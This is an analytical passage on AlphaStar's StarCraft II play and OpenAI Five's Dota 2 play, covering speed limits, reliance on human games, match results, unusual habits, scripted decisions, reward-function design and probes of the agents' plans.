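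### Tighter limits and the Grandmaster rating

The new version could play all three races and had to use a camera. DeepMind also limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds, down from 50 under the December rule, though the two rules may have counted actions slightly differently. A single action under the new rule could select units, give an order and pick a target, which the game's own counter might record as three actions. AlphaStar still had some advantages, such as being able to select any set of units directly.

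In the summer of 2019, AlphaStar played anonymously on the European servers against players who had agreed to possibly face it. After 44 days of league training, the final version won 61 of 90 games. Vinyals and colleagues report 25 wins in 30 games as Protoss and 18 in 30 with each of the other two races. These results placed it above 99.8% of ranked players and in the Grandmaster league with all three races.

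The speed figures from these games are much easier to defend than those from December. As Protoss, AlphaStar averaged 187 effective actions per minute, slightly more than the human players' 165, but it peaked at 587, compared with 1,814 for the humans. TLO said its control was excellent but no longer felt superhuman. He had advised DeepMind on the limits and co-authored the paper, so his approval was not independent. Korzekwa found peaks of no more than 380 APM in replays that players had posted, none of them in combat.

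The limits also seem to have changed AlphaStar's strategies. TLO told Rock Paper Shotgun that its play had been "a little bit degenerate" before the restrictions, with agents often favouring one unit and winning with a single perfectly executed attack. He saw more varied play soon after DeepMind lowered the speed limit. His account supports the critics' view of the December matches, and he had little reason to take their side.

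An experiment by Vinyals and colleagues points in the same direction. They trained agents under different speed limits and compared their ratings.

| Speed limit, relative to the one used online | Rating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

Halving the limit made almost no difference, while removing it made the agents weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents may have spent their training perfecting their control of units and explored fewer strategies. But these agents trained for a limited time and faced other programs in the tests, so extra speed might still have helped against MaNa.

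AlphaStar still had trouble adapting. In games that people identified as AlphaStar's, Korzekwa saw it trap itself behind its own buildings, crowd its army into dangerous bottlenecks, and persist with a strategy that was clearly failing. Lowko, a Dutch player and commentator, beat an account that dropped workers into his base to fight. In the replay, he noticed that the account never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts players use to select parts of their army. As far as Korzekwa knew, no human plays at that level without them.

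Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that other players noticed three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, and DeepMind had to start switching accounts. Dave Churchill, a StarCraft AI researcher quoted in the article, called AlphaStar the strongest StarCraft program yet but thought it remained vulnerable to strategies it had not seen. The online test was not designed to measure this vulnerability. Most opponents did not know they were playing AlphaStar, so they had little chance to find a weakness and exploit it again, and Vinyals and colleagues say their results do not directly measure how AlphaStar would cope with such repeated exploitation.

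### Training without human games

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned without human games, but Vinyals and colleagues found them essential in StarCraft. An agent has about 10^26 possible actions at each step and makes thousands of choices before it learns whether it has won. If an agent that is good with ground units tries building aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so training will push it back to ground units. It is extremely unlikely to stumble on the long sequence of actions needed to build aircraft and use them well.

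Vinyals and colleagues first trained a policy to imitate human play, using 971,000 replays from the top 22% of players. They then refined it on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. On its own, this policy played better than 84% of people on the servers.

DeepMind also penalized the agent throughout reinforcement learning whenever its action probabilities differed from those of the policy it had learned by imitating human players. The penalty made the agent less likely to abandon human ways of playing before it had learned to use them, but still allowed unusual moves.

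DeepMind's researchers sometimes gave a main agent a strategy taken from a human game and rewarded it for following that strategy. The strategy included a list of the first 20 units and buildings to make. This reward depended on how many changes were needed to turn the agent's own list into the human one. The main reward was still +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

The researchers trained agents with some or all of the steps to see how much each one contributed. From the third row on, each row adds one method to the row above it.

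| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| Penalty for departing from the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| Human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

On the same scale, a bot that never acts scores 0, and the game's easiest built-in opponent, meant for beginners, scores 418. The agent trained without human data scored well below that opponent. When training started from the imitation policy, reinforcement learning added only 84 points to that policy's score. The largest further gain came from keeping the agent close to human play while it learned.

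This experiment used the shorter training runs, so it does not prove that an agent could never learn StarCraft from scratch. Silver said in early 2019 that a preliminary version had beaten the game's built-in bots with basic strategies after learning entirely by self-play. But professionals are much stronger than those bots, and nothing in the published results suggests that AlphaStar could have reached their level without human games.

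The result also bears on how original AlphaStar was. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, a professional who advised DeepMind, called its play "unimaginably unusual" and wondered how many of the game's possibilities professionals had explored. But AlphaStar found its strategies by starting from human play, and its training penalised it for departing from that play. The penalty probably made its departures smaller, but AlphaStar would hardly have been able to play at all without human games.

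### Adoption by professionals

Building extra workers was the AlphaStar habit most likely to catch on, because it does not require unusual speed. Players discussed the idea widely in early 2019, but almost two years later a forum commenter reported that professionals had not adopted it. The commenter followed the GSL, South Korea's leading StarCraft II league, and counted 1,003 games there since AlphaStar's demonstration. As far as the commenter knew, nobody in those games had built surplus workers as a defence against raids. Some players had built them for other reasons, such as planning to move them to a new base or being trapped in their own base by an opponent. The commenter believed professionals had concluded that AlphaStar was wrong.

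This evidence is weaker than the studies of professional Go because it comes from one person's memory of one league and does not extend beyond 2020. Players could also have tried the idea in practice games and rejected it without anyone seeing. But a clearly superior habit should have shown up at least occasionally in a thousand games at the highest level, so any advantage for human players was probably small.

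StarCraft professionals also had less help testing an AI's ideas than Go players, who could use open-source programs. With the 2019 paper, DeepMind released AlphaStar's online games and an outline of its training code, but not a trained agent, so professionals could watch how AlphaStar played but not try their own strategies against it.

StarCraft's developer also keeps changing the game. The agents that beat TLO and MaNa played version 4.6.2, and by the following summer AlphaStar was playing version 4.9.3 on different maps. Even if extra workers or massed Stalkers had been the right choice in December 2018, later changes to units or maps could have made them wrong before anyone had tested them properly.

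## OpenAI Five's play in Dota 2

OpenAI trained OpenAI Five to play the video game Dota 2 at about the same time as AlphaStar. Unlike AlphaStar, which could hardly play StarCraft II without human games to learn from, OpenAI Five began with random actions and learned by playing against itself. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions 2–0. Players noticed that it had several habits professionals avoided. But OpenAI's programmers had written fixed rules for some of its decisions, and spectators could not always tell which behavior it had learned.

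### Heroes, lanes and gold

Dota 2 is a game for two teams of five. Each player controls one character, called a *hero*, and a team wins by destroying the *ancient*, the main building in the other team's base. Three paths, called *lanes*, connect the bases, and both sides send a steady stream of weak computer-controlled fighters, called *creeps*, along them. Heroes buy items with gold, which they earn by killing creeps and enemy heroes and by destroying buildings. They also gain experience, which raises their level and improves their abilities. As in StarCraft, a team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings.

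A dead hero returns after a wait that grows with the hero's level. A player can pay gold for a *buyback* to revive the hero at once, but can't use another for some time. Professional teams usually give most of their gold to two or three *core* heroes, who gain the most from expensive items. The other heroes, called *supports*, protect the cores and get little gold.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five as five copies of a single neural network, each controlling one hero. In training, the agents played 80% of their games against their current selves and 20% against older versions. Their average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, close to the 250 typical of people. Because each agent controlled only one hero, they also gained less from raw speed than AlphaStar did. But at every step they received exact figures for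 everything their team could see, while a person has to look those figures up.

### From the benchmark to the world champions

OpenAI held a public benchmark match on 5 August 2018 against five players from the top 0.05%, four of whom had played professionally. OpenAI (2018) reports that OpenAI Five won the first two games in under 22 and 25 minutes, while an even game usually takes about 45. For the third game, the audience deliberately picked a poor set of heroes for OpenAI Five. It lost that game, in which it had estimated its chance of winning at 2.9%.

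In those games, a simplified rule gave each hero its own invulnerable *courier*, a unit that carries items from the shop. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) explains that the agents developed their high-pressure style because constant deliveries of healing items let them keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. OpenAI switched to the normal single, vulnerable courier only days before The International, the annual world championship.

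The agents lost both games there, to the Brazilian team paiN Gaming and to a group of Chinese stars. According to PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players* (2018), the agents fought well and kept pace on kills but fell behind on gold, because they were worse at moving around the map and taking objectives. The Wire observed that their heroes tended to stay together even when they didn't need to. OpenAI did not blame the new courier rule. The opponents were also much stronger than those at the benchmark, and a third party had chosen the heroes.

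Berner and colleagues list the major matches, including several that OpenAI played in private.

| Date | Opponent | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Benchmark team | 2 | 1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1 | 2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and Chinese stars | 0 | 2 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 | 0 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4 | 0 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3 | 0 |
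| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2 | 0 |

OpenAI (2019) attributes the improvement after August to longer training, which used eight times as much computing power in total. OG had won The International in 2018, though Irpan noted that they were only 11th in one ranking by the time they played OpenAI Five.

WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that OG chose an unorthodox line-up for the first game to exploit the agents' suspected weaknesses. OG led by 19 kills to 16 after 18 minutes, according to The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros* (2019). The agents then killed three heroes in a row, and the program announced that it had a 95% chance of winning. Within two minutes they broke into OG's base, and they won 38 minutes into the game. The second game was one-sided and lasted 21 minutes.

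The 95% figure baffled the commentators. In LiquidDota's *Jerax Interviewed after playing OpenAI*, OG's Jesse "JerAx" Vainikka thought the figure gave the program's chances against itself, and that OG's real chances had been much better than it implied. His explanation fits the training, in which the network learned to predict winners from self-play games. The agents won, but one game is not enough to show whether 95% was right.

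### Habits that professionals avoided

OpenAI Five mostly played as people do. Dotabuff, a Dota statistics and analysis site, remarked that it had arrived at the same basic arrangement of heroes and many of the same tactics that players had developed over 15 years. An early version repeatedly gave up the lane safest for its own heroes to control the enemy's safe lane. OpenAI (2018) acknowledged that this was already the prevailing professional tactic. The commentator William "Blitz" Lee said he had learned it only after eight years of play, when a professional team told him.

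OpenAI Five's strangest habit was using buybacks early. Professionals usually save a buyback for late in the game, when heroes stay dead longer and a single lost fight can decide the game. From about level nine, OpenAI Five bought back most of its heroes immediately and sent them to collect more gold and experience. Dotabuff wrote that this is usually a sign of frustration in a human player.

The choice looks wasteful. Suppose a buyback costs 600 gold and saves 40 seconds for a hero who collects 500 gold a minute. The hero earns back only about 330 gold in that time, so the buyback is worthwhile only if the extra experience, or the hero's presence in a fight or at a threatened tower, is worth the other 270. Dotabuff thought it was, because the agents kept their lead in experience and could always fight as a team. Their heroes were also fairly equal in wealth, which kept the price of each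 buyback down.

Player.One credited immediate buybacks with turning the first game against OG. It also quoted a tweet by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, about the test games: "the bots buy back, the humans laugh, and then the humans lose". Irpan, however, wondered whether early buybacks had real value or whether the program was "just playing weird".

The agents learned to buy back early. A script controlled buybacks until 14 December 2018, when OpenAI began handing the decision to the policy. It did so gradually because, in an earlier attempt, the policy had used buybacks worse than the script. The reward may have encouraged early buybacks, since agents lost no reward when they spent gold. Berner and colleagues do not compare the final agents with a version that saved its buybacks, so the agents' wins do not show whether buying back early was good play or a weakness they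 overcame.

OpenAI Five also shared gold and experience more evenly. At the end of the first game against OG, its richest hero was worth about 7,000 gold more than its poorest, according to The Game Haus' *DOTA 2* (2019). The difference for OG was more than 18,000. Professionals concentrate gold because some heroes gain much more strength from it late in the game. OpenAI argued that spreading it out made the team's damage peak sooner, so the agents could win fights early and finish the game quickly. JerAx, a support player, found that neutralizing one opponent was not enough when all five had good items.

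Part of the difference in wealth came from winning, because supports on the winning side of a fight earn gold too. The agents had also moved somewhat closer to human practice during training by giving more to their strongest heroes. One reader of Dotabuff's article raised a more serious objection, which was that the restricted game left out many heroes that are good at killing creeps and holding towers. With those heroes, a team could survive the early attacks until its rich cores became too strong. If so, the strategy of sharing gold evenly suited the restricted game but might work poorly in the full game.

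The agents' movement between lanes is easier to explain. Professional teams often start with two heroes in each side lane and one in the middle, and mostly keep them there for the opening minutes. OpenAI Five began moving heroes as soon as they reached level three. If one hero teleports from the bottom lane to the top, the team can attack there with three heroes against two. The hero left at the bottom now collects all of that lane's experience, so the team loses little, and a kill usually earns more than the teleport costs.

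JerAx said the agents were very good at judging where each hero was and how long it needed to arrive. The constant pressure made it hard for OG's players even to discuss what to do. This style of play was not new. Dotabuff compared it to that of CDEC, a team that came second at The International in 2015 with a star player who moved between lanes in much the same way.

Professionals tend to retreat when their heroes are close to death, but OpenAI Five often attacked. In the first game against OG, its Crystal Maiden, a fragile support, was surrounded and had less than 10% of her health left. She used her most powerful ability anyway, teammates arrived, and OpenAI Five killed three heroes and lost one. WIN.gg noted that OpenAI Five's heroes frequently survived fights with very little health. Berner and colleagues credit the agents with judging precisely when such a risk was worthwhile.

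A hero with 100 health can safely stay in a fight if the enemy can do only 90 damage before help arrives, but the player has to know the damage almost exactly. Dotabuff doubted that people could make such calculations. As with AlphaStar's Stalkers, the choice to stay may have been right for the program but wrong for a person playing the same hero.

The agents were also quicker to use consumable items and slow-recharging abilities than people, who tend to save them for a better opportunity. If an ability takes 100 seconds to recharge, a player who uses it whenever it is ready can do so 12 times in 20 minutes, while one who waits an extra 50 seconds each time can use it only eight times. Waiting is worthwhile only if it makes each use at least one and a half times as effective.

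Berner and colleagues describe this habit from players' general impressions and do not measure whether it helped. A script may have contributed to the agents' free use of healing items and other consumables. For much of the game, it automatically bought a replacement whenever an agent used one up, so the agents had less reason than a person to ration them.

None of these habits was necessarily decisive. Dotabuff concluded that OpenAI Five won mainly by making correct split-second decisions in fights, though the site still encouraged players to try the strategies.

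### Restrictions and scripted decisions

The match against OG used 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes. OpenAI also removed the items and power-ups that let one player control several units at once. Berner and colleagues say this avoided extra technical work. The Game Haus reports that the developers gave a different reason in a panel discussion before the match, saying that such items would have given the agents an unfair advantage. Both reasons are plausible. The program could see only what its own team could see, though it took in all of that at once. The Register wrongly listed a view of the whole map as another advantage.

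Irpan regretted the small pool of heroes. He had hoped that an AI might find strong heroes and strategies that professionals had overlooked, and it could not do that with heroes it never played.

Several of OpenAI Five's decisions were scripted rather than learned: which items to buy and in what order, which abilities to improve at each level, which items a hero kept ready for use, and where the courier went. OpenAI randomly varied the purchases and upgrades in training so that the agents would cope with different opponents, but in matches the agents followed fixed lists.

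Some people praised OpenAI Five for behavior that came from these scripts. One reader of Dotabuff's article admired how the hero Viper took its poison attack first, to help with kills, when people would take an ability that earns more gold. The script also gave the job of buying wards, which reveal part of the map for the whole team, to the heroes predicted to end up poorest, as human teams traditionally do. Another reader thought the agents were unselfish because they bought wards whenever they needed them.

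To choose heroes, OpenAI used the network's learned estimates of the winning chances for all 4,900,896 possible match-ups and searched them for the best pick at each turn. When OG began by choosing Earthshaker, the program's estimate of its chances rose from 52.8% to 65.1%. But Berner and colleagues explain that the agents had trouble with the geometry of one of Earthshaker's abilities, so teams with that hero did worse in training. The hero's low rating reflected how badly the agents played it, so it was poor evidence that OG had made a mistake.

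In *OpenAI Five Finals Intro*, Brockman said that the program's style of play was its own and "truly creative". That description fits the movement between lanes and the buybacks, which nobody had programmed, but not the purchases or the order of upgrades.

### The public Arena

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against the agents in OpenAI Five Arena. Unlike most of AlphaStar's online opponents, these players knew they were playing an AI, and they could return as often as they liked. OpenAI had switched off the agents' learning, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, so a method that worked once could work again.

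Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams, winning 99.4% and losing 42 games to 29 teams. Its 7,215 wins included 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, some right after hero selection. Without those games, it won 4,075 out of 4,117, or about 99.0%. This lower figure probably slightly understates its performance, because people often quit when they were already losing.

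Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, was the first to win, after about 459 games. Only four teams won more than once, and two of these won 13 games between them, including a streak of ten.

*OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7,215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how the team with the ten-game streak won. Its players avoided big fights and *split-pushed*, attacking in separate lanes at the same time. They also killed the agents' creeps before they reached the base. Buildings are much harder to destroy when the attackers have no creeps nearby, so the agents could not finish the game even when their heroes were stronger. The players used invisibility to escape ambushes and to attack buildings. They also bought items that do extra damage to buildings, and once the ancient was exposed, they destroyed it before the agents returned to defend it.

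Split-pushing was a standard professional response to a stronger opponent. JerAx said that OG would have done it against a human team, but had been too confident of winning fights that the agents had correctly judged to be in their own favour. His teammate Johan "N0tail" Sundstein believed that OG would win very reliably if it played 50 games. The ten-game streak makes this more believable, as does the record of Team Secret, which lost quickly in August 2018 but won the next two games. But Lithium, SG Esports and Alliance each played three or four games against later versions and won none.

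*Our New DoTA-Playing Overlords* quotes OpenAI as saying that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-programmed bots. Thousands of teams tried and very few won twice, which supports this claim. However, a skilled team could beat OpenAI Five repeatedly by refusing the fights it was best at. Brockman said that the scripted parts were a clear weakness that more training would not fix, but that the agents could still learn to deal with invisibility.

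### What professionals took from it

The clearest report of players adopting an AI's style concerns a simpler program that OpenAI built in 2017 for one-against-one games. OpenAI said that dozens of professionals practised against it. According to Blitz, everyone had since adapted to its fast style. He knew the professional scene well but was not independent, because he advised OpenAI on Dota. One-against-one Dota is also a much smaller game than the team version, with no gold to divide among teammates.

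For the full game, the evidence mostly shows interest in OpenAI Five's ideas. JerAx told LiquidDota that the usual division between rich cores and poor supports was a strong habit and not always right. He had long believed this, and said the match had convinced him that there were "better ways of playing Dota". Asked what he might add to his own game, he mentioned teamwork, attention to objectives and a less narrow view of the two roles, but not buybacks.

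Professionals had little chance to test the ideas further. OpenAI published replays of the matches but retired the program after the Arena, so players had only four days to practise with it. Go professionals, by contrast, could keep studying with open-source programs.

Even if professionals later used early buybacks more often, the cause could be a change to the game rather than imitation of OpenAI Five. Valve, which makes Dota 2, was updating the game about every two weeks in 2018, and players would have reason to buy back earlier if an update made buybacks cheaper or available more often. A fair test would compare professional games played under the same buyback rules just before and just after OpenAI Five's match against OG in April 2019.

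## OpenAI Five's reward function and what it predicted

Berner and colleagues published the full list of events that earned OpenAI Five a reward, with the size of each reward. Readers can use it to check how much of the agents' play, including their early buybacks, was predictable without watching a game.

### The reward table

Each agent made about 20,000 decisions in a typical game. A reward given only at the end would have provided very little information about which decisions were good, so OpenAI used a shaped reward, which also scored events during the game. At the start of the project, team members who knew Dota 2 chose the events and their weights. The main ones were as follows.

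| Event | Reward | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5, depending on the tower | Every hero on the team |
| Taking the Aegis | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | The hero who gained it |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per unit | The hero who gained it |
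| Dying | −1 | The hero who died |
| Being in the wrong lane | −0.15 per second | The hero in that lane |

Barracks are buildings in a team's base, and losing them makes the enemy's creeps stronger. The Aegis is an item that revives its carrier once. A team gets it by killing Roshan, a powerful neutral creature that stays in a lair.

Before the agents received these rewards, OpenAI subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's, so that one team's gain was always the other's loss. Without this correction, both teams could have earned plenty of reward by killing creeps and leaving each other alone. The correction also meant that each hero received 5 for winning a game and −5 for losing.

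Heroes become much stronger as a game goes on and collect gold faster, so the last part of the game would have dominated training. To prevent this, OpenAI scaled down every reward except the one for winning:

reward at minute T = listed reward × 0.6^(T/10)

The factor was 0.6 at minute 10, 0.36 at minute 20 and 0.13 at minute 40. At the start of a game, collecting 833 gold earned a hero as much reward as winning. By minute 40, a hero had to collect about 6,400 gold to earn the same reward.

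The last adjustment was a setting called *team spirit*, written τ, which determined how far the heroes shared their rewards:

hero's reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

If one hero earns 4.0 and its teammates earn nothing, a team spirit of 0.3 gives that hero 3.04 and each teammate 0.24. At 1.0, all five receive 0.8. OpenAI raised the setting from 0.3 to 1.0 during training. In smaller tests, completely selfish agents learned fastest at the very beginning, probably because each agent's reward was easier to trace to its own actions, but a setting of 0.5 soon worked better.

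### The buyback calculation

Agents lost no reward when they spent gold, which makes a large difference to the 600-gold buyback in the earlier example. If the buyback returns a hero to the game a minute sooner, and the hero earns 500 gold and 500 experience in that minute, the team ends up 100 gold worse off. But the hero gains 500 × 0.006 + 500 × 0.002 = 4.0 in reward before the time factor, or 1.44 after it at minute 20, and loses none for the buyback. This makes early buybacks much less puzzling, though the figures are only an illustration and Berner and colleagues give no such calculation.

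A different rule for gold would have changed the result. OpenAI modelled its reward loosely on *potential-based shaping*, which gives an agent extra reward equal to the change in a score for its situation. Anything the agent gains and then loses cancels out, which guarantees that the extra rewards do not change which policy is best. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee does not apply to their reward, and gold is one reason. If agents had lost 0.006 of reward for each unit of gold they spent on a buyback, the 600 gold would have reduced their reward by 3.6 before the time factor, leaving a gain of only 0.4.

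The calculation also leaves out the items the gold would have bought. Better items help a hero win fights and destroy towers, which earn reward later. The revived hero might also die again before its next buyback was available.

With these effects included, someone could have used the same table to predict that the agents would save their buybacks. Suppose saving one until minute 35 would raise the team's chance of winning by ten percentage points. Winning rather than losing is worth 10 to each hero, so the saved buyback is worth 1.0 to each. At full team spirit, the 1.44 from the early buyback comes to only 0.29 each.

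The agents gave less weight to distant rewards, and by the end of training a win 15 minutes away counted for about a third of its full value. That reduces the 1.0 to 0.34, so saving the buyback is still slightly better. If saving it raised the chance of winning by only five percentage points, buying back early would be better. The right choice depends on how much saving the buyback raises the chance of winning, which is not in the table and which the agents could only learn by playing.

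### Habits that the weights did and did not suggest

Some of the agents' priorities do follow from the weights. In June 2018, OpenAI reported that the commentator Blitz rated the agents as about average at *last-hitting*, landing the killing blow on a creep to collect its gold. But they were good at choosing which objectives to attack. By the published weights, a last hit was worth about 0.4 to one hero, while even the cheapest tower was worth 2.25 to each of the five heroes, for a total worth about 28 last hits. The reward therefore encouraged agents to neglect creeps to attack a tower.

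The barracks may be another example. Each base has barracks for melee creeps and for ranged creeps, and the table lists the same reward for both. In a Reddit question-and-answer session that OpenAI's nadipity hosted in April 2019, a colleague said the agents had found it unexpectedly hard to learn to destroy the melee barracks first, as people prefer to do. He said there was a small chance that people were wrong to prefer this.

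Other habits are harder to find in the table. Players often walk in front of their own creeps to slow them down, so that the fighting starts closer to their tower. OpenAI had taught its one-against-one program this trick, called creep blocking, by rewarding it directly. Later, a team member left a two-against-two version training while he was on holiday, and it learned creep blocking without that reward.

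The agents were more willing than people to attack with a hero close to death, although the reward weights for health would have suggested more caution. Losing the first tenth of a hero's health reduced the reward by 0.10, while losing the last tenth reduced it by 0.44, in addition to the penalty for dying. A kill could bring in enough reward to justify the risk if the agent judged the fight accurately, but the table of weights doesn't show how accurate the agents would become.

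The weights also give no reason to expect an even distribution of gold. At full team spirit, the immediate reward for a unit of gold or for the Aegis did not depend on which hero collected it. The agents could therefore learn who should carry the Aegis only from what happened afterwards. In a Reddit thread started by the user gwern during The International in 2018, one commenter objected that the agents had given the Aegis to supports, who contributed much less than the heroes dealing most of the damage.

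### How the style changed during training

OpenAI made only minor changes to the reward weights, but the agents' style changed greatly. Berner and colleagues describe early agents that sought large group fights instead of gathering resources. These agents either won in under 20 minutes or fell behind and lost slowly, often after more than 45 minutes. Later agents gave more of the gold to their strongest heroes, as human players do, and avoided fights when they were behind. According to OpenAI, the version that beat OG won 99.9% of its games against the August 2018 version, although the test used the newer version's edition of the game.

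Berner and colleagues caution that the agents' style is hard to analyse rigorously and was "likely influenced by our shaped reward function". This is very plausible, because much of the reward came from events other than winning. But the reward weights stayed nearly the same, so they cannot explain the change in style by themselves.

OpenAI did change the *horizon*, which controls how quickly a reward loses value the further away it is in time, lengthening it from 60 seconds to 840 during training. With a horizon of H seconds, a reward t seconds away keeps a fraction e^(−t/H) of its value. A win ten minutes away therefore keeps 49% of its value with the 840-second horizon but only 0.005% with the 60-second one, which would have given the agents almost no reason to prepare for it.

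Berner and colleagues tested the effect of the horizon by taking a skilled agent trained at 180 seconds and training it further at several different horizons. Longer horizons made the agent win more often, up to somewhere between 6 and 12 minutes, though the gains shrank. This fits the shift from early fights to gathering resources, but the test measured only the agent's strength and didn't track how its style of play changed.

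The training games also affected what the agents learned. An early one-against-one agent beat other programs but struggled against people. It began to beat people after OpenAI randomly varied the heroes' health, speed and starting level during training. OpenAI Five trained with similar variations. It learned to use wards and fight Roshan in mid-2018, which OpenAI credited to "integrating new features and randomizations".

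A large reward may not be enough if agents never discover it. Taking the Aegis, which Roshan drops when killed, earned each hero a reward of 5, as much as winning the game. But early agents were too weak to kill Roshan and learned to stay away. They still avoided him once they were strong enough, because they had not learned that killing him led to a reward. OpenAI therefore set Roshan's health randomly between zero and its normal value in each training game, so that weak agents sometimes killed him and discovered the reward.

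OpenAI Five still had trouble with Roshan in August 2018. The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros* (2018) describes the agents lingering outside Roshan's lair during their loss to paiN Gaming, which gave the other team time to attack towers. The reward function could explain why the agents went to the lair, but not why they hesitated outside it.

At another stage, all five heroes tended to stay together in one lane and fight anyone who approached. This brought more reward in the short term but wasted the gold and experience available in the other lanes. OpenAI responded by assigning each hero to random lanes at the start of a training game and penalising it for leaving them before a randomly chosen time.

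The lane penalty was so severe that 27 seconds in the wrong lane cancelled out the 4.0 that the hero in the buyback example earned in a minute. The final agents still moved between lanes far more often than people do, which someone who saw the penalty in the table might not have expected. A later experiment with the lane assignments switched off suggested that they had provided little benefit.

One of the developers said in the Reddit session that the early movement between lanes had surprised him, because a hero that leaves its lane loses reward immediately and benefits later. Another said that nobody had programmed the agents' habit of attacking as a group of five. The first developer thought the agents underestimated how well these attacks would work against people, because they had practised only against copies of themselves, which defended very well.

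The way OpenAI introduced new features also mattered. Its first attempt to hand buybacks from the script to the policy failed. The agents adapted the rest of their strategy to games in which both teams wasted buybacks, and became weaker overall. During the later, gradual handover, OpenAI watched the agents' rating, and whenever it fell, went back and increased the policy's share of the training games more slowly. The reward for a buyback was the same in both attempts, but the agents learned to use buybacks under different conditions.

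### Training with fewer rewards, and training again

If the shaped reward produced the style, agents rewarded only for the result should play differently. Berner and colleagues ran a small experiment with such agents, removing all the intermediate rewards and setting the horizon to one hour. They measured strength on the TrueSkill scale, where random play scores 0 and a lead of about 8.3 points means winning roughly 80% of games. The agents reached 155, well above the score of about 100 for OpenAI's scripted program, but needed far more training than agents with the shaped reward. They played the opening less well and learned to coordinate fights towards the end of the game.

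This is some evidence that the intermediate rewards shaped the agents' early play. The evidence is limited because the two kinds of agent also had different horizons, and 155 is far below the 254 of the version that beat OG. With enough training, agents rewarded only for winning might have ended up playing much like OpenAI Five, or quite differently.

OpenAI Five's network could get better at winning without earning more shaped reward. While debugging, a developer found that when 128 of the network's learned numbers were replaced with zeros, it won about 55% of its games against the unaltered version. Its shaped reward stayed about the same, which Berner and colleagues think is why training had not produced the improvement.

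*Gym-μRTS* (2021), which describes a simple strategy game for AI research, uses a similar shaped reward and warns that agents can earn more from other useful actions than from winning. A win earns 10 and each unit of resources harvested earns 1, so harvesting eleven units earns more than winning.

A published table may also differ from the reward that agents received. OpenAI disclosed in June 2018 that a bug had given earlier agents a large penalty for reaching level 25. Those agents had still beaten amateur teams, so the developers had not noticed the mistake from their results.

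After the match against OG, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game and with the final training program, without the many changes that OpenAI Five had gone through. Rerun took about two months and a fifth of the computing power, and won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. So even after ten months of training, OpenAI Five was far from the best player its reward could produce, and a prediction that assumed ideal play would have overestimated its skill.

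Berner and colleagues do not describe Rerun's style of play, so their paper doesn't show whether it also developed early buybacks and OpenAI Five's other unusual habits. They do report that, as Rerun trained, its estimates of who was winning the first game against OG came to resemble OpenAI Five's, but two agents with similar estimates could still buy back at different times.

Rerun also had a problem that OpenAI Five had avoided by accident. The Divine Rapier is a powerful item that its owner drops when killed, so the enemy can pick it up. When Rerun's agents started using it, they became weaker, and they improved again only in a repeat of the experiment without the item. OpenAI Five received the Rapier later in training, after team spirit had reached 1.0. Berner and colleagues suspect the item made rewards too erratic for less cooperative agents to learn from.

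### Reading the agents' plans

The developers knew the exact reward function but could not explain everything the agents did. When a Reddit user asked why the agents sometimes placed four wards on the same spot, one developer suggested that they were making room for more valuable items, but added that the team could "only theorize". OpenAI therefore also looked for signs of the agents' plans inside their networks. An early attempt, which OpenAI showed after its benchmark match in August 2018, predicted where a hero would be six seconds later.

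Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, tried to look further ahead using the network's *hidden state*, the set of numbers it carries from one moment to the next as its memory. They trained small additional networks, called decoders, to predict from these numbers which buildings a hero would soon attack, where it would go, and whether it was about to kill someone or die.

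To train a decoder, Raiman and colleagues gave each moment a target value, which was 1 just before the event and shrank slightly with each earlier step, to about 0.61 a minute before. The training data came in 34-second slices, which were too short to contain many of the events. To account for anything beyond the end of a slice, they used the decoder's own prediction for the slice's last moment, much as a value function learns from its estimate of the next position.

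In the first game against OG, a decoder predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map. Fifty-five seconds later, the agents were about to destroy those towers, and the decoder was already predicting an attack on towers inside OG's base, which began 29 seconds after that. In the second game, a decoder predicted an attack on a tower in the base but dropped the prediction when an enemy hero came to defend it. Raiman and colleagues conclude that the agents planned their objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

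The predictions are impressive, but they are weaker evidence of planning than this conclusion suggests. The hidden state also contains information about where the heroes are and how strong they are. An experienced spectator can often use the same information to guess which tower will be attacked next, without knowing what any player intends. Raiman and colleagues do not compare their decoders with ones that received only the visible state of the game. If those had predicted attacks just as early, the hidden state would have added nothing about the agents' intentions. A more direct test would have been to change the part of the hidden state that a decoder relied on and check whether the agents then chose a different tower.

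## The strategy that beats superhuman Go programs

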